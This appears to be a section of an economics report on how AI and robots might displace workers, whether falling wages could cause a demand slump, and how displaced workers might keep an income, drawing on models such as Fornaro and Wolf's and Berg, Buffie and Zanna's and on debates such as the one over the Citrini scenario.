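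The most difficult objection concerns the tasks that machines can't do, which are the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model. Binder expects workers freed from other tasks to do them, but those tasks may be scattered in many places. In a debate with Cotra, Lee points out that if robots at a mine in Chile can't do 1 percent of the work, someone has to be at the mine to do it, so a million spare office workers in Chicago would not help much.

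### Cotra and Lee on machines that need nobody

Cotra's ten-year forecast and Lee's 50-year one are for what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, which could keep making more of itself if every human died. In January she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might even arrive within five years. In their debate, Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never arriving.

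Lee and Cotra agree that once factories are making a good robot, costs and output follow a fairly predictable path. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots. They disagree about whether today's humanoids already count as that prototype. Cotra also sees a second route, in which very capable AI skips humanoids and designs tiny self-copying machines. Lee doubts that AI could invent something so new so quickly, which is part of why their forecasts differ.

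The number of people still needed along the way matters more to workers than the final date. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI running, and suggested that a few thousand might be enough with better robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the awkward jobs are spread over so many places. A later post in Planned Obsolescence separates adequacy, Cotra's term for when machines can barely keep an industry going alone, from supremacy, her term for when people only get in the way. Between the two, people would still add to what the machines produce, and some employers would still pay for them.

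Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 percent of each job, which would keep most industries between those points for a long time. One person could then produce 20 to 100 times as much, and an industry would need to sell that many times as much to keep all its staff. If output doubled every year, it would grow twentyfold in a little over four years. With growth that fast, partial automation needn't leave people without work, provided someone bought the products. If growth stayed at its usual few percent a year, most of those jobs would disappear.

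Lee says he would change his mind if humanoids became cheap, repairable and common. If other robots improved quickly but humanoids stayed rare, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would watch for better robot hands and for machines taking over more of the work at TSMC. According to Denain and Rivière, output of humanoids doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025, but few of those robots do useful work, so this growth would not yet persuade Lee.

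## Whether falling wages would leave robots without buyers

Estimates of how fast factories could build robots assume that someone will buy what the robots make. Martin Ford, who has written about automation since 2009, doubts this. He argues that workers are also customers, so an economy that stops paying wages loses its buyers.

Ford argued in The Fiscal Times' *Why Robots Are Worse for the Economy Than You Think* that only people and governments buy things simply because they want or need them. A carmaker buys steel and robots because it expects to sell cars, and if nobody buys the cars it will switch the robots off. Firms can sell to one another, but the chain has to end with a person or a government. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and most consumers depend on somebody's wages. When a machine replaces a worker, "that machine does not go out and consume".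 The economist Paul Krugman had imagined a society that kept getting richer while the owners of the robots took all the gains. Ford replied that such a society would stop getting richer, because investors won't back new products if they expect few customers.

### Buying robots and buying what they make

The objection that robots would lack buyers often combines two separate claims, that displaced workers couldn't afford robots and that nobody could afford what robots make.

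Falling wages would leave workers less able to buy robots, but that wouldn't stop robots from spreading, because firms buy most machines. Hand weavers didn't buy the power looms that replaced them, and sharecroppers in Mississippi didn't buy the tractors. Firms buy machines out of profits or with borrowed money, and recover the cost from the wages they save. Robots for the home are an exception, since a family without an income won't buy a machine to fold its laundry.

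The second claim is more serious, because a robot saves wages only while there is work for it. The quarter-pace robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in 14 months if it runs 16 hours a day, but takes 27 months if its owner has orders for only eight hours of work a day. Banks also look at a firm's likely sales before they lend, so a deep enough slump could stop firms from buying robots that would be worth the price in normal times.

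### How investment can replace lost wages

A simple economy shows how large the problem could be. Workers spend everything they earn, owners spend half of their income, and firms invest a fixed amount in buildings and machines. There is no government or foreign trade. Output equals total spending:

output = workers' income + half of owners' income + investment

Since workers and owners divide the whole output between them, this simplifies to

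output = 2 × investment ÷ (1 − labour share)

If investment is 20 and the labour share is 60 percent, output is 100. The table shows what happens if automation cuts the labour share to 45 percent.

| | Labour share | Investment | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | 20 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Investment unchanged | 45% | 20 | 73 | 33 | 40 |
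| Investment boom | 45% | 27.5 | 100 | 45 | 55 |

In the second row, firms could produce at least as much as before, but they sell 27 percent less. Owners as a group gain nothing from paying out a smaller share in wages, because their sales fall by as much as their wage bill. In the third row, extra investment exactly replaces the lost spending and output stays at 100. Workers still lose a quarter of their income, so they can end up much worse off even without a slump.

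A 15-point fall in the labour share is large but not absurd. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP rises by about a third but the total wage bill hardly changes, because higher average pay roughly offsets the lost jobs. Labour's share of income therefore falls by roughly a quarter, as in the example.

The extra investment is 7.5 percent of output, which is a lot, but a robot-building boom that doubled American spending on buildings and equipment would add 13 percent of GDP. Such a boom would also create jobs for builders and factory workers, so the labour share would fall by less. Spending on AI alone had already reached about 2 percent of American GDP in February, according to *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a research note from the trading firm Citadel Securities. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks,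 credits AI investment with helping to hold up world growth despite higher tariffs.

The danger is therefore greatest when investment is weak. Investment could be weak if AI took over office work several years before robots were good enough to buy, because firms would save on salaries but have little reason to spend the savings on factories. This is the case shown in the second row of the table. The five-step argument implies a gap of a few years between office automation and useful robots.

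The other dangerous moment is the end of a boom. If investment fell back from 27.5 to 20 once firms had all the machines they wanted, output would fall from 100 to 73. Connolly (2026) describes something similar in the summer of 2000, when company leaders realised that the demand for everything they were building would not arrive. Their investment had created the demand, which faded just as the new supply became available.

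Falling share prices would make this worse, but probably not by much. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, calculates that if American share prices fell back toward their usual level relative to profits, households would lose about $10 trillion. People usually cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar they lose on shares, so the loss would reduce consumption by about $200 billion a year, or less than 1 percent of GDP. A collapse in the construction of data centres and robot factories would do more damage.

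The example is exaggerated, because real workers have savings and unemployment benefits, and central banks cut interest rates when spending falls. But it shows that the outcome depends on the share of their income that owners spend and the amount that firms invest.

### Why firms would automate anyway

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms would keep automating even if they all foresaw that it could shrink the market.

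In their illustration, AI does a task for 30 percent of what a worker costs. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost income from new jobs or benefits, and they spend half of their income on the products of the industry that laid them off. Replacing a worker paid $100 saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. If ten firms share the market equally, the firm that replaced the worker loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose $31.50. Each further task is harder to automate than the last. The firm keeps automating until the extra difficulty costs it $66.50 a task, although the ten firms together would do best to stop at $35. An agreement to stop there would collapse, because each firm gains by breaking it whatever the others do.

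In that illustration, some automation still raises the industry's total profit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also assume at first that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. When they relax that assumption, the gap narrows but doesn't close. Their model covers only one industry, so it leaves out what the owners spend elsewhere in the economy. The model is better evidence that firms would automate too much than that the whole economy would shrink.

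Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, find that an economy can settle in either of two states. They describe a region where law firms, accountants and designers either keep teams of staff who work with AI or replace much of the team with AI that they pay for by use. Teams earn a higher margin on each sale, but the firm has to pay them even when sales are low. Staff spend much of their pay locally, while the fees for AI go to a supplier somewhere else. If all the firms keep their teams, local spending is high enough to support them. If they all automate, spending falls so far that any firm that rebuilt its team alone would lose money, even though every firm would earn more if they all kept their teams.

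This applies to a region but not to the whole world, because the AI supplier's owners and staff spend part of its income. It suggests a slump could be severe in places that lose office jobs even if national spending holds up. The economist Tyler Cowen, who otherwise dismisses the objection, shares this worry. He thinks regions with energy and data centres could become much richer while people are slow to move there.

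Banerjee and Wang argue that firms with uncertain sales prefer AI because they pay for it only when they have orders. A robot is more like a salaried team, because the firm has to pay for it before knowing how much work there will be. Weak demand could therefore lead firms to replace office staff with AI but discourage them from buying robots, unless suppliers rented robots out by the hour.

### How automation could cause a slump

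*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) gives the most complete account of the problem, with a model of the whole economy that includes the central bank. It divides production into tasks that machines can do and tasks that only people can do, and AI increases the number that machines can do. Workers spend all their wages. Capitalists, who represent the richest tenth of the population, like to hold wealth for its own sake and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Wages in money terms adjust slowly.

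In one numerical example, the capital share rises from 40 to 43 percent over a few years, and the economy becomes able to produce 10 percent more. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, output falls by 7 percent instead.

The fall happens because capitalists' total income in the model doesn't change when the interest rate is constant, just as owners' income stayed at 40 in the second row of the table. If that same income is now 43 percent of output instead of 40, output must be 40/43 of what it was. Workers then get a smaller share of a smaller output, which cuts their income by about 12 percent.

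Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity". A firm that replaces workers with machines cuts its costs, lowers its price and takes customers from others. Its former workers buy less from everyone, but the firm ignores this because other firms bear almost all of the loss. When enough firms do the same, sales fall for those that haven't automated and can fall even for those that have.

In the model, investment doesn't make up for the lost demand. Firms need more machines for each dollar of sales, which should raise investment, but they also expect fewer sales. The two effects cancel exactly, so firms spend no more on machines than before. A robot boom that fills the gap is therefore not guaranteed, because it depends partly on how much firms expect to sell.

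Fornaro and Wolf don't claim that a slump is the most likely outcome. They looked only at how AI changes which tasks machines do. They accept that if AI also speeds up scientific discovery, expectations of faster growth might lead firms to invest more and owners to spend more.

### What interest rates and subsidies can do

If the central bank keeps everyone employed by adjusting interest rates, the same automation produces a boom led by investment. Firms invest because they need more machines to use the new technology fully. Workers' consumption falls at first, then rises above its starting level once output has grown enough to outweigh their smaller share of it.

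Inflation is the first of two problems that could get in the way. When machines take over tasks, firms want fewer workers at the old wage, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Since employers rarely cut wages in money terms, prices have to rise instead. The country could have fast productivity growth, a weak job market and high inflation at the same time. MishTalk's *Fed's Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI* quotes Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warning that the usual tools might not relieve unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation.

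The second problem comes after firms have built the new machines. Investment falls back, and consumption is too weak to replace it because workers receive less of the country's income. The central bank has to cut interest rates to keep people employed, but it can't push them much below zero. If that isn't low enough, output stays below what the economy could produce, and weak sales discourage investment further. This is a more formal version of the dangerous end to a boom.

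Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies. The government would tax capitalists and use the money to pay part of firms' wage bills. A subsidy makes workers cheaper to employ, which holds down prices, and it also gives workers more to spend. Cutting taxes on labour would have the same effect. In their simulation, a constant subsidy keeps output higher and inflation closer to its target.

Both remedies would also change the incentive to buy robots, which the model leaves out because it assumes that firms always automate everything they can. Lower interest rates make a robot cheaper to finance, so the usual remedy for unemployment would encourage more automation. A wage subsidy would discourage it. If the government paid 20 percent of a $30 wage, the quarter-pace robot would save its owner $24 of labour for every four hours it worked instead of $30, and its payback time would rise from 14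 months to about 21. The subsidy would hardly matter for a robot nearly as fast as a person.

### What it would take for the economy to shrink

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and ten owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most ten of each a day. Once machines catch all the fish, the workers move to coconuts and may be better off, because fish is cheap. Once machines also pick the coconuts, the workers have no income. The owners still want only 200 items a day, so most of the machines' capacity of 10,000 goes unused.

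Two things have to be true for the island to shrink. Workers must have nowhere left to go, and owners must run out of things they want. Imas turns this into a formula:

output = basic consumption ÷ (1 − the part of each extra dollar that people spend)

Basic consumption is what people buy whatever their income. In his example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. With a labour share of 60 percent, average spending is 62 cents of each extra dollar, and basic consumption of 38 gives output of 100. If AI then cuts the labour share to 5 percent, average spending drops to 23.5 cents. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people are already close to having enough, so basic consumption rises only to 40. Output falls to about 52.

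Imas concludes that falling wages would "probably not" leave robots without buyers, partly because the labour share would have to collapse. How far it would have to fall depends on how people respond to cheaper goods, so his conclusion depends more on their appetite for new things than on the labour share itself. With his figures, if basic consumption rises only from 38 to 40, output shrinks once the labour share drops below about 57 percent, a fall of three percentage points. If basic consumption doubled instead, the labour share could fall to about 6 percent before output shrank.

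History supports Imas's view that people keep wanting more, though not more of every product. By the 1990s the real price of lighting had fallen about 40,000-fold since 1800, but people don't use 40,000 times as much light. They have also started buying things their ancestors never imagined, such as air conditioning and foreign holidays. Imas expects AI to create more products like these, and governments to act before the economy shrinks.

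The formula leaves out investment. When Imas adds it, he finds that keeping output at 100 after the labour share collapses would require investment to rise from 15 percent of output to more than half. He calls this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. Robots that can build robot factories would provide such investments, and Binder's calculations include economies that reinvest half of their output. Imas's slump is therefore a danger mainly if AI eliminates office wages and robots don't create enough profitable investment.

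Imas also describes how an economy could shrink because people save too little, rather than too much as the owners on the island do. In *Robots Are Us*, Seth Benzell and colleagues assume that young people save for retirement out of their wages, and that these savings pay for the country's machines. When old software replaces programmers, wages fall, so the young save less and there is less money for machines. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below where it started. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. An economy can't have both problems at once, and too little saving seems less likely because AI profits go largely to people who save a lot.

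*The Demand Externality of Automation* (Bayraktar, 2026) originally presented the loss of workers' spending as a reason firms might automate too much. Bayraktar revised the paper in July, retitled it *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, and now warns against blaming the model's losses on a separate shortage of demand. In the model, prices adjust freely and everything firms produce is used, so output can fall only if the economy becomes able to produce less.

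The revised paper compares two sets of assumptions with an economy that doesn't automate:

| | Adverse case | Productivity-led case |
|---|---|---|
| Output | −22% | +44% |
| Consumption | −51% | +18% |
| Machines and buildings | −20% | +63% |

The adverse case assumes that automation does three harmful things at once. It removes much of the work of less skilled people, makes it harder for them to move into more skilled work, and makes existing machines and buildings obsolete so fast that they lose about 19 percent of their value a year instead of 6. The productivity-led case assumes larger productivity gains, less displacement and little obsolescence. The adverse results depend heavily on the assumption about moving up. If automation had no effect on people's chances of moving between skill levels, output in the adverse case would be about 7 percent higher than without automation, although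 consumption would still be 29 percent lower.

Bayraktar also lists concentrated ownership among the conditions for the adverse case, but it has little effect on total consumption. Raising the share of automation profits that goes to the country's own households from zero to 60 percent increases consumption by less than 2 percent. Even in the productivity-led case, less skilled people with few savings consume about 17 percent less than they would without automation.

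Bayraktar places the United States slightly on the adverse side of the boundary between the two cases. This is weak evidence because the result depends on how much income exposed workers are assumed to lose for each dollar of AI profit. If they lost 2.1 cents instead of the assumed 2.5, the country would be on the other side.

### The Citrini scenario and its critics

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a version of Ford's objection, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 index of large companies has fallen 38 percent from its peak. Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on better AI, which lets them lay off more. The displaced workers spend less and take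 service jobs, where they push down wages. Companies that sell to consumers then cut costs by buying more AI. The result is what the memo calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never reaches ordinary people.

Investment in AI may not replace the spending lost when wages fall. For example, if a firm that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI switches to spending $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI, its AI spending quadruples but its total spending falls by $15 million. If most firms bought AI this way, AI companies could boom while overall spending fell.

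Critics replied that AI makes goods cheaper, so a given income buys more. This is the strongest reply for the long run, but a family that has lost its income gains nothing from lower prices. Debts also don't shrink when prices fall, which matters in a country with $13 trillion of home mortgages. And if Binder is right that physical goods would become more expensive early in a robot boom, the benefit of cheaper goods would be smallest in the years when displaced workers most needed it.

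Critics, including Citadel Securities, also pointed out that firms and shareholders can reinvest profits, spend them or pay them in tax. In the worked example, output would stay at 100 without any extra investment if owners spent 64 percent of their income instead of half. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), Cowen adds that new products would tempt people to spend, and asks where AI companies' revenue would come from if nobody could buy anything. That is a serious objection to the most extreme version of the scenario, but a weaker one to a slump in which people buy somewhat less of everything.

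Citadel Securities also argues that, as a matter of accounting, if output rises, then consumption, investment, government purchases or net exports must have risen too. That is true, but it doesn't show that output will rise. In the worked example, the accounts balance whether output is 73 or 100.

If falling wages cut consumer demand, government spending is the most dependable way to replace it, but governments have to act in time. In the example, a government that borrowed and spent 7.5 would raise output as much as the investment boom. Noah Smith argues in the Noahpinion post *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that AI probably won't crash the economy and that we know what to do if it does. Ford doubts that governments could be the main customer forever, and Fornaro and Wolf show that interest-rate cuts alone might not be enough.

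In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht criticizes Citrini for applying what happens to a handful of software companies to an economy with six million firms. He adds that about half of the country's workers are in fields such as health care and construction, which AI affects much less. His criticism is fair about the scenario's speed, since two years is very little time for the damage to spread so far.

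Part of the scenario holds up despite the criticism. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst, compared the scenario to Engels' pause, when British wages lagged behind output. Robert Allen told the Financial Times that he thinks another such pause began in Britain and the United States in the early 1970s. If he is right, wages can lag for half a century without the economy running out of customers. That is evidence against a sudden collapse, but workers could still face decades of lagging wages.

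### Whether growth needs mass consumers

The most radical reply to Ford is that an economy could grow by making machines that make more machines, with almost no role for ordinary consumers. In *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, Mao argues that firms stop investing when investment no longer earns a return, not simply because consumers stop buying. Investment-led booms in the United States, the Soviet Union and China all ended. Mao argues that they ended because only people could turn new products into further productivity gains. Cars, for example, made other industries more productive by letting workers travel further. If AI can invent things and spread the gains itself, companies could sell mainly to one another and outgrow the consumer market.

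National accounts support Mao's view in the short run. Statisticians treat the steel in a car as an input, but they count a new robot as final output in the year a firm buys it. Ford is right that the firm wants the robot only for what it will produce, but it can produce another robot for another growing firm, and this chain can continue for a long time before it ends in a sale to a consumer.

In Binder's simple economy of machines and materials, consumers only slow growth. It needs electricity, ore and factories that can use each other's output, none of which depend on a mass market.

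The growth does need somebody who wants it. The capitalists in Fornaro and Wolf's model like to hold wealth as well as spend it, and a government might want more factories for military reasons. If owners consumed half of an output that doubled every 20 months, their consumption would grow 64-fold in ten years. If they couldn't consume that much, more of the output would go into machines and growth would speed up further, as long as they still thought investing was worthwhile.

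Such an economy would also be fragile. A firm that makes machines for machine-makers depends on its customers' plans to expand, and if those customers lose confidence, it can't sell the surplus to households instead. The 2000 collapse that Connolly describes came when firms stopped believing in future demand, even though people still had wages.

Today's robots are also far from making growth possible without mass consumers. They work in car plants, warehouses and pharmacies, and nearly everything those places sell ends up with consumers. Until robots can do most of the work of building robots, Ford's objection applies in full, and weak wages could slow their spread. Mao's reply becomes relevant only after that, under the conditions Binder's calculations assume.

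Mao suggests watching for high unemployment and low inflation during strong GDP growth, a falling share of household consumption in GDP, and rising profits from sales between businesses. Low inflation is the least reliable of these signs, because Fornaro and Wolf would expect high inflation in the early years if the central bank tried to keep everyone employed.

Mao regards this future as a disaster. Ford's argument offers workers some comfort, because it gives owners a selfish reason to make sure their customers have money. If companies can grow by selling to each other, that reason disappears, and displaced workers would have to get an income some other way.

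## How displaced workers could still have an income

A displaced worker can live on wages from another job, on income from property, or on transfers, which are government payments that people don't work for. Most people now live mainly on wages. Optimists expect wages to recover after automation, as British wages did after 1840.

### Wages that fall before they rise

*Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) estimates how long a recovery could take. Its model has two kinds of capital: ordinary capital, such as buildings and vans, which makes workers more productive, and robots, including AI software, which do the workers' tasks. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, so only capitalists save and invest.

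In the simplest version, robots compete with people for every task. With the starting values in the model and an elasticity of substitution of 2.5 between robots and people, small changes affect the wage roughly like this:

percentage change in wage = 0.7 × percentage growth in ordinary capital − 0.02 × percentage growth in robots' work

The second number is small because only 4 percent of national income comes from robots at the start. It rises as that share increases, and the stock of robots grows much faster than the stock of buildings. In one simulation, robots become three times as productive, with most of the improvement coming in the first 15 years. Investors put their money into robots, and ordinary capital shrinks by 4 percent in five years. Wages drop and take twenty years to return to their starting level.

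Wages eventually recover as investors add ordinary capital, such as buildings and vans. More robots make this capital more profitable, just as more workers would, so investors add it until workers are scarce again. In the model by Berg and colleagues, long-run output is 71 percent higher and wages are 24 percent higher, although labour's share of income falls from 61 to 44 percent. When they held ordinary capital fixed, wages ended up 11 percent lower.

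The wait would be longer if robots were closer substitutes for people. In a second version, robots can do only some tasks and workers move freely to the rest, much as the five-step argument expects office workers to do. Moving doesn't help much, because displaced people crowd into the remaining tasks. Wages stay below their starting level for 27 years if the elasticity is 2.5. If it is 5, they stay below it for 38 years and are about a fifth lower at the worst point. In a simulation with an elasticity of 10, the low-wage period lasts 142 years. A higher elasticity also makes the eventual gain larger, but the workers who lost pay would be dead by then.

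Nobody knows what the elasticity will be for future robots. Data on older computers suggest about 2, and in the simplest version of the model, wages fall at first if the elasticity is above about 1.4. It is therefore easier to predict that wages will fall temporarily than how long the fall will last.

In a third version, robots replace only less skilled workers, whose wages fall by 26 to 56 percent and don't recover. Skilled workers gain, partly because they own capital. If AI automated office work first, many skilled workers would lose wages instead, though they would be more likely than less skilled workers to have savings.

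### If machines can do everything

In this model, wages never recover if robots are perfect substitutes for people, because the cost of a robot limits the wage however many buildings and vans investors add. The economy keeps growing, but labour's share of income falls toward zero. In one simulation, wages settle 13 percent below where they started.

*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a forum post by the economist Philip Trammell, argues that full automation could also raise wages. Even if a robot could do a person's job with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, it might not be cheaper than the person. Trammell reasons that the kilowatt-hour would then produce something valuable, so power plants could charge a lot for it. He compares adding robots to population growth, which need not lower wages if equipment grows in proportion.

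The effect on wages depends on whether robots improve faster than other equipment. If ordinary capital has a weight of 0.35 in production, Trammell's formula and Berg and colleagues' formula for perfect substitutes both imply that a 10 percent improvement in robots alone lowers the wage by about 3.5 percent. In Trammell's formula, an equal improvement in all machines leaves the wage unchanged.

Wages would fall further if a world full of robots left each worker with less land and energy. Trammell thinks this effect is weak today because natural resources receive a small share of income, but an economy that doubled every year would soon be very different from today's. Wages could also fall if investors stopped buying tools for people and instead bought machines that work alone, as in the comparison with horses.

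Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, show that labour's long-run share of income depends on whether robots can replace people in building robots. In their example, a robot factory with unlimited equipment can make at most two robots from one worker's labour. If each robot does half of a person's work or less, robots building robots use up at least as much labour as they add, so people remain essential and labour keeps half of national income. If each robot does more than half, robots can take over the robot factories too. Labour's share then falls toward zero, provided some households are patient enough to keep investing and customers don't keep shifting their spending toward things that people make best.

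Even then, wages can rise without limit if there are always some jobs in which a person adds far more than a robot, and if retraining for them stays affordable. If robots are reasonably good at everything, wages reach a ceiling. The theory doesn't predict when any of this would happen, so it is little help to a 45-year-old who has just lost an office job.

### Living on capital

Ray and Mookherjee argue that labour's share of income shrinks because a person can own any number of machines but can supply only one person's labour. Workers who owned enough machines would therefore be protected.

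Most Americans already own some capital, but most of them own little. According to The Motley Fool, an investment website, 58 percent of adults told Gallup in April 2026 that they owned stock, and a 2025 Federal Reserve survey found that 61 percent had a retirement account. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) puts the median holding in the bottom half at $12,600, based on a 2022 survey.

The richest 1 percent own more stock than the bottom 90 percent combined. They held $55 trillion, or 31.7 percent of all household wealth, in the third quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). CBS News reported that rising AI share prices have mostly benefited wealthier households because they keep more of their wealth in shares.

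In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the annual return on capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. Someone with $12,600 invested would then earn about $1,050 a year, only about $230 more than without AI. Replacing a $60,000 salary at that return would take about $720,000 in investments.

A displaced worker might try to save that much while physical jobs still paid well. Someone who saved $10,000 a year for ten years at an 8.3 percent return would have about $147,000, which would bring in about $12,000 a year. That would usefully supplement other income but wouldn't be enough to live on.

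### When investors no longer need workers' savings

Workers' savings also help pay for new machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which owners' savings alone can pay for further automation. It treats AI as a kind of labour that people can own and accumulate like capital.

Suppose an economy with an income of 100 has to invest 20 to keep automating. Workers earn 60 and save 5 percent of it, which is 3. Owners earn 40 and save 45 percent, which is 18, so they need 2 from the workers' savings. If automation moves 10 of income from workers to owners, the owners save 22.5 and can pay for all the investment themselves.

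Breakaway can happen while people still do many tasks. It can even happen when further automation lowers output, if enough income moves to the owners. Investors might start relying less on workers' savings before breakaway, since they can see that wages will shrink and that raising money from many small savers has costs.

Workers could still buy shares after breakaway, but they might not have the wages to do so. A household loses that opportunity once its pay covers only living costs, which could happen long before breakaway. Edhan and Hellman add up saving across the whole economy, so they can't show which households could buy shares in time.

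Wages don't always fall during breakaway. In the model, more AI lowers workers' total income only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and people is above 1 divided by capital's weight in production, which is about 3 if that weight is a third. Below that level, more AI raises workers' income, so they could save more even as the economy came to need their savings less.

### The cost of replacing lost pay

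Korinek and colleagues calculate that, in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI. That is roughly the combined US spending on Social Security and Medicare, the main public pension and health programmes for older people. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent better off after the transfer.

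The 9 percent is probably somewhat too high because it is based on total pay in cognitive occupations. An office worker's old pay counts as lost even if they now earn a wage as a builder.

Owners of capital could cover the whole cost with about a third of their extra income, or about half of what remains after they replace worn-out equipment. Berg and colleagues made a similar calculation for the twenty years of low wages they simulated and found that protecting workers would take an average of 32 percent of capitalists' extra income after depreciation. The cost never exceeds 2.7 percent of GDP, because wages fall less in their simulation.

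Korinek and colleagues say that transfers as large as those in their extreme scenario have never followed a technological change. When Chinese imports displaced American workers, most of those who lost out got no compensation.

Compensating displaced workers would be harder to afford if AI replaced many people without raising output much. In one such case, GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but fully compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

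### Why public budgets could weaken

Governments would have to raise this money while income was moving from wages to capital, which they tax less. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that European Union countries take 37 percent of labour income in tax but less than 20 percent of capital income. When a euro moves from wages to profits, governments lose about 17 cents in tax.

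In the paper's main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services such as health care and education. Output grows by 12 percent, but the budget deficit rises by nearly 1 percent of output because tax receipts grow more slowly than the economy and people want more health care and education as they get richer. The increase in the deficit ranges from 0.4 percent of output in Luxembourg to 1.4 percent in Slovakia, mainly because the gap between taxes on labour and on capital is much bigger in Slovakia.

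If governments froze public services at their present level, the deficit would instead fall by 1.5 percent of output. Services could grow by about 7 percent without adding to the deficit, but people would want them to grow by about 11 percent. Bastani and colleagues assume full employment, so the deficit would be larger than they estimate if many people lost their jobs and claimed benefits.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls by 15 percentage points. At European tax rates, that would lower tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 2.6 percentage points. Receipts from taxes on labour and capital would still rise by about a fifth, while the economy would grow by a third. A government could afford to help displaced workers, but it would probably have to raise taxes on capital.

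### Cash, shares or subsidised jobs

| | Who pays | What could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Taxpayers, every year | Payments may be too small, and later governments can cut them |
| Shares in a public fund | Taxpayers or business owners, while the fund grows | The fund may be too small when jobs disappear, and share prices can fall |
| Employment subsidies | Taxpayers, every year | People without jobs get nothing, and the cost rises as robots improve |

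Cash payments can reach people who have no job and no savings. But if the United States divided 9 percent of today's GDP equally among its roughly 270 million adults, each would get only about $10,000 a year. Paying only people who had lost a job to AI would allow larger payments, but it would exclude young people whom firms never hired.

Payments can also grow more slowly than the economy. In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, benefits tied to wages grow by 2.8 percent while the economy grows by more than 12 percent. This would ease pressure on the budget at the expense of people who depend on the benefits.

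A public fund would give people a share of profits, so their income would grow with the economy. But the fund would need to be worth slightly more than a year's GDP to pay out 9 percent of GDP annually at a return of 8.3 percent. At today's GDP, that is about three fifths of what the richest 1 percent own. If the government put in 1 percent of GDP a year and reinvested the returns, building the fund would take nearly thirty years if GDP didn't grow, and longer if it did.

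The fund would also lose value in a stock market crash, and a government that bought shares late in an AI boom might pay too much for them. American households had a record 33 percent of their wealth in stocks at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

Fornaro and Wolf recommend an employment subsidy to prevent a slump, and its cost depends on how cheaply robots can do the same work. Four of the quarter-pace robots described earlier do one person's work for about $16 an hour, so the government would have to pay $14 of a $30 wage to make hiring a person as cheap. If one of these robots worked at 80 percent of a person's pace for the same hourly cost, one person's work would cost about $5 an hour and the government would have to pay $25 of the wage.

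All three depend on taxing capital, and economists disagree about how harmful that would be. Berg and colleagues suspect such taxes would be especially damaging, because wages recover in their model only when investors add more capital. They suggest studying a tax that would buy shares for workers, collected in the early years when returns are unusually high. Trammell points out that high taxes can discourage productive people from working, but robots don't need an incentive. Both points can be true, since a tax wouldn't stop existing robots from working but could discourage investors from building more.

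Trammell guesses that full automation might lead to so much redistribution that inequality shrinks. A reader of his post worried that owners who received most of the income might also gain the political power to block redistribution.

Countries that import their AI and robots would have a further problem, because much of the profit would go to foreign owners. If foreigners financed all the new capital in Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, and governments taxed only their own residents' capital income, the deficit would rise by 2.9 percent of output, compared with 0.8 percent if governments taxed capital where firms used it.
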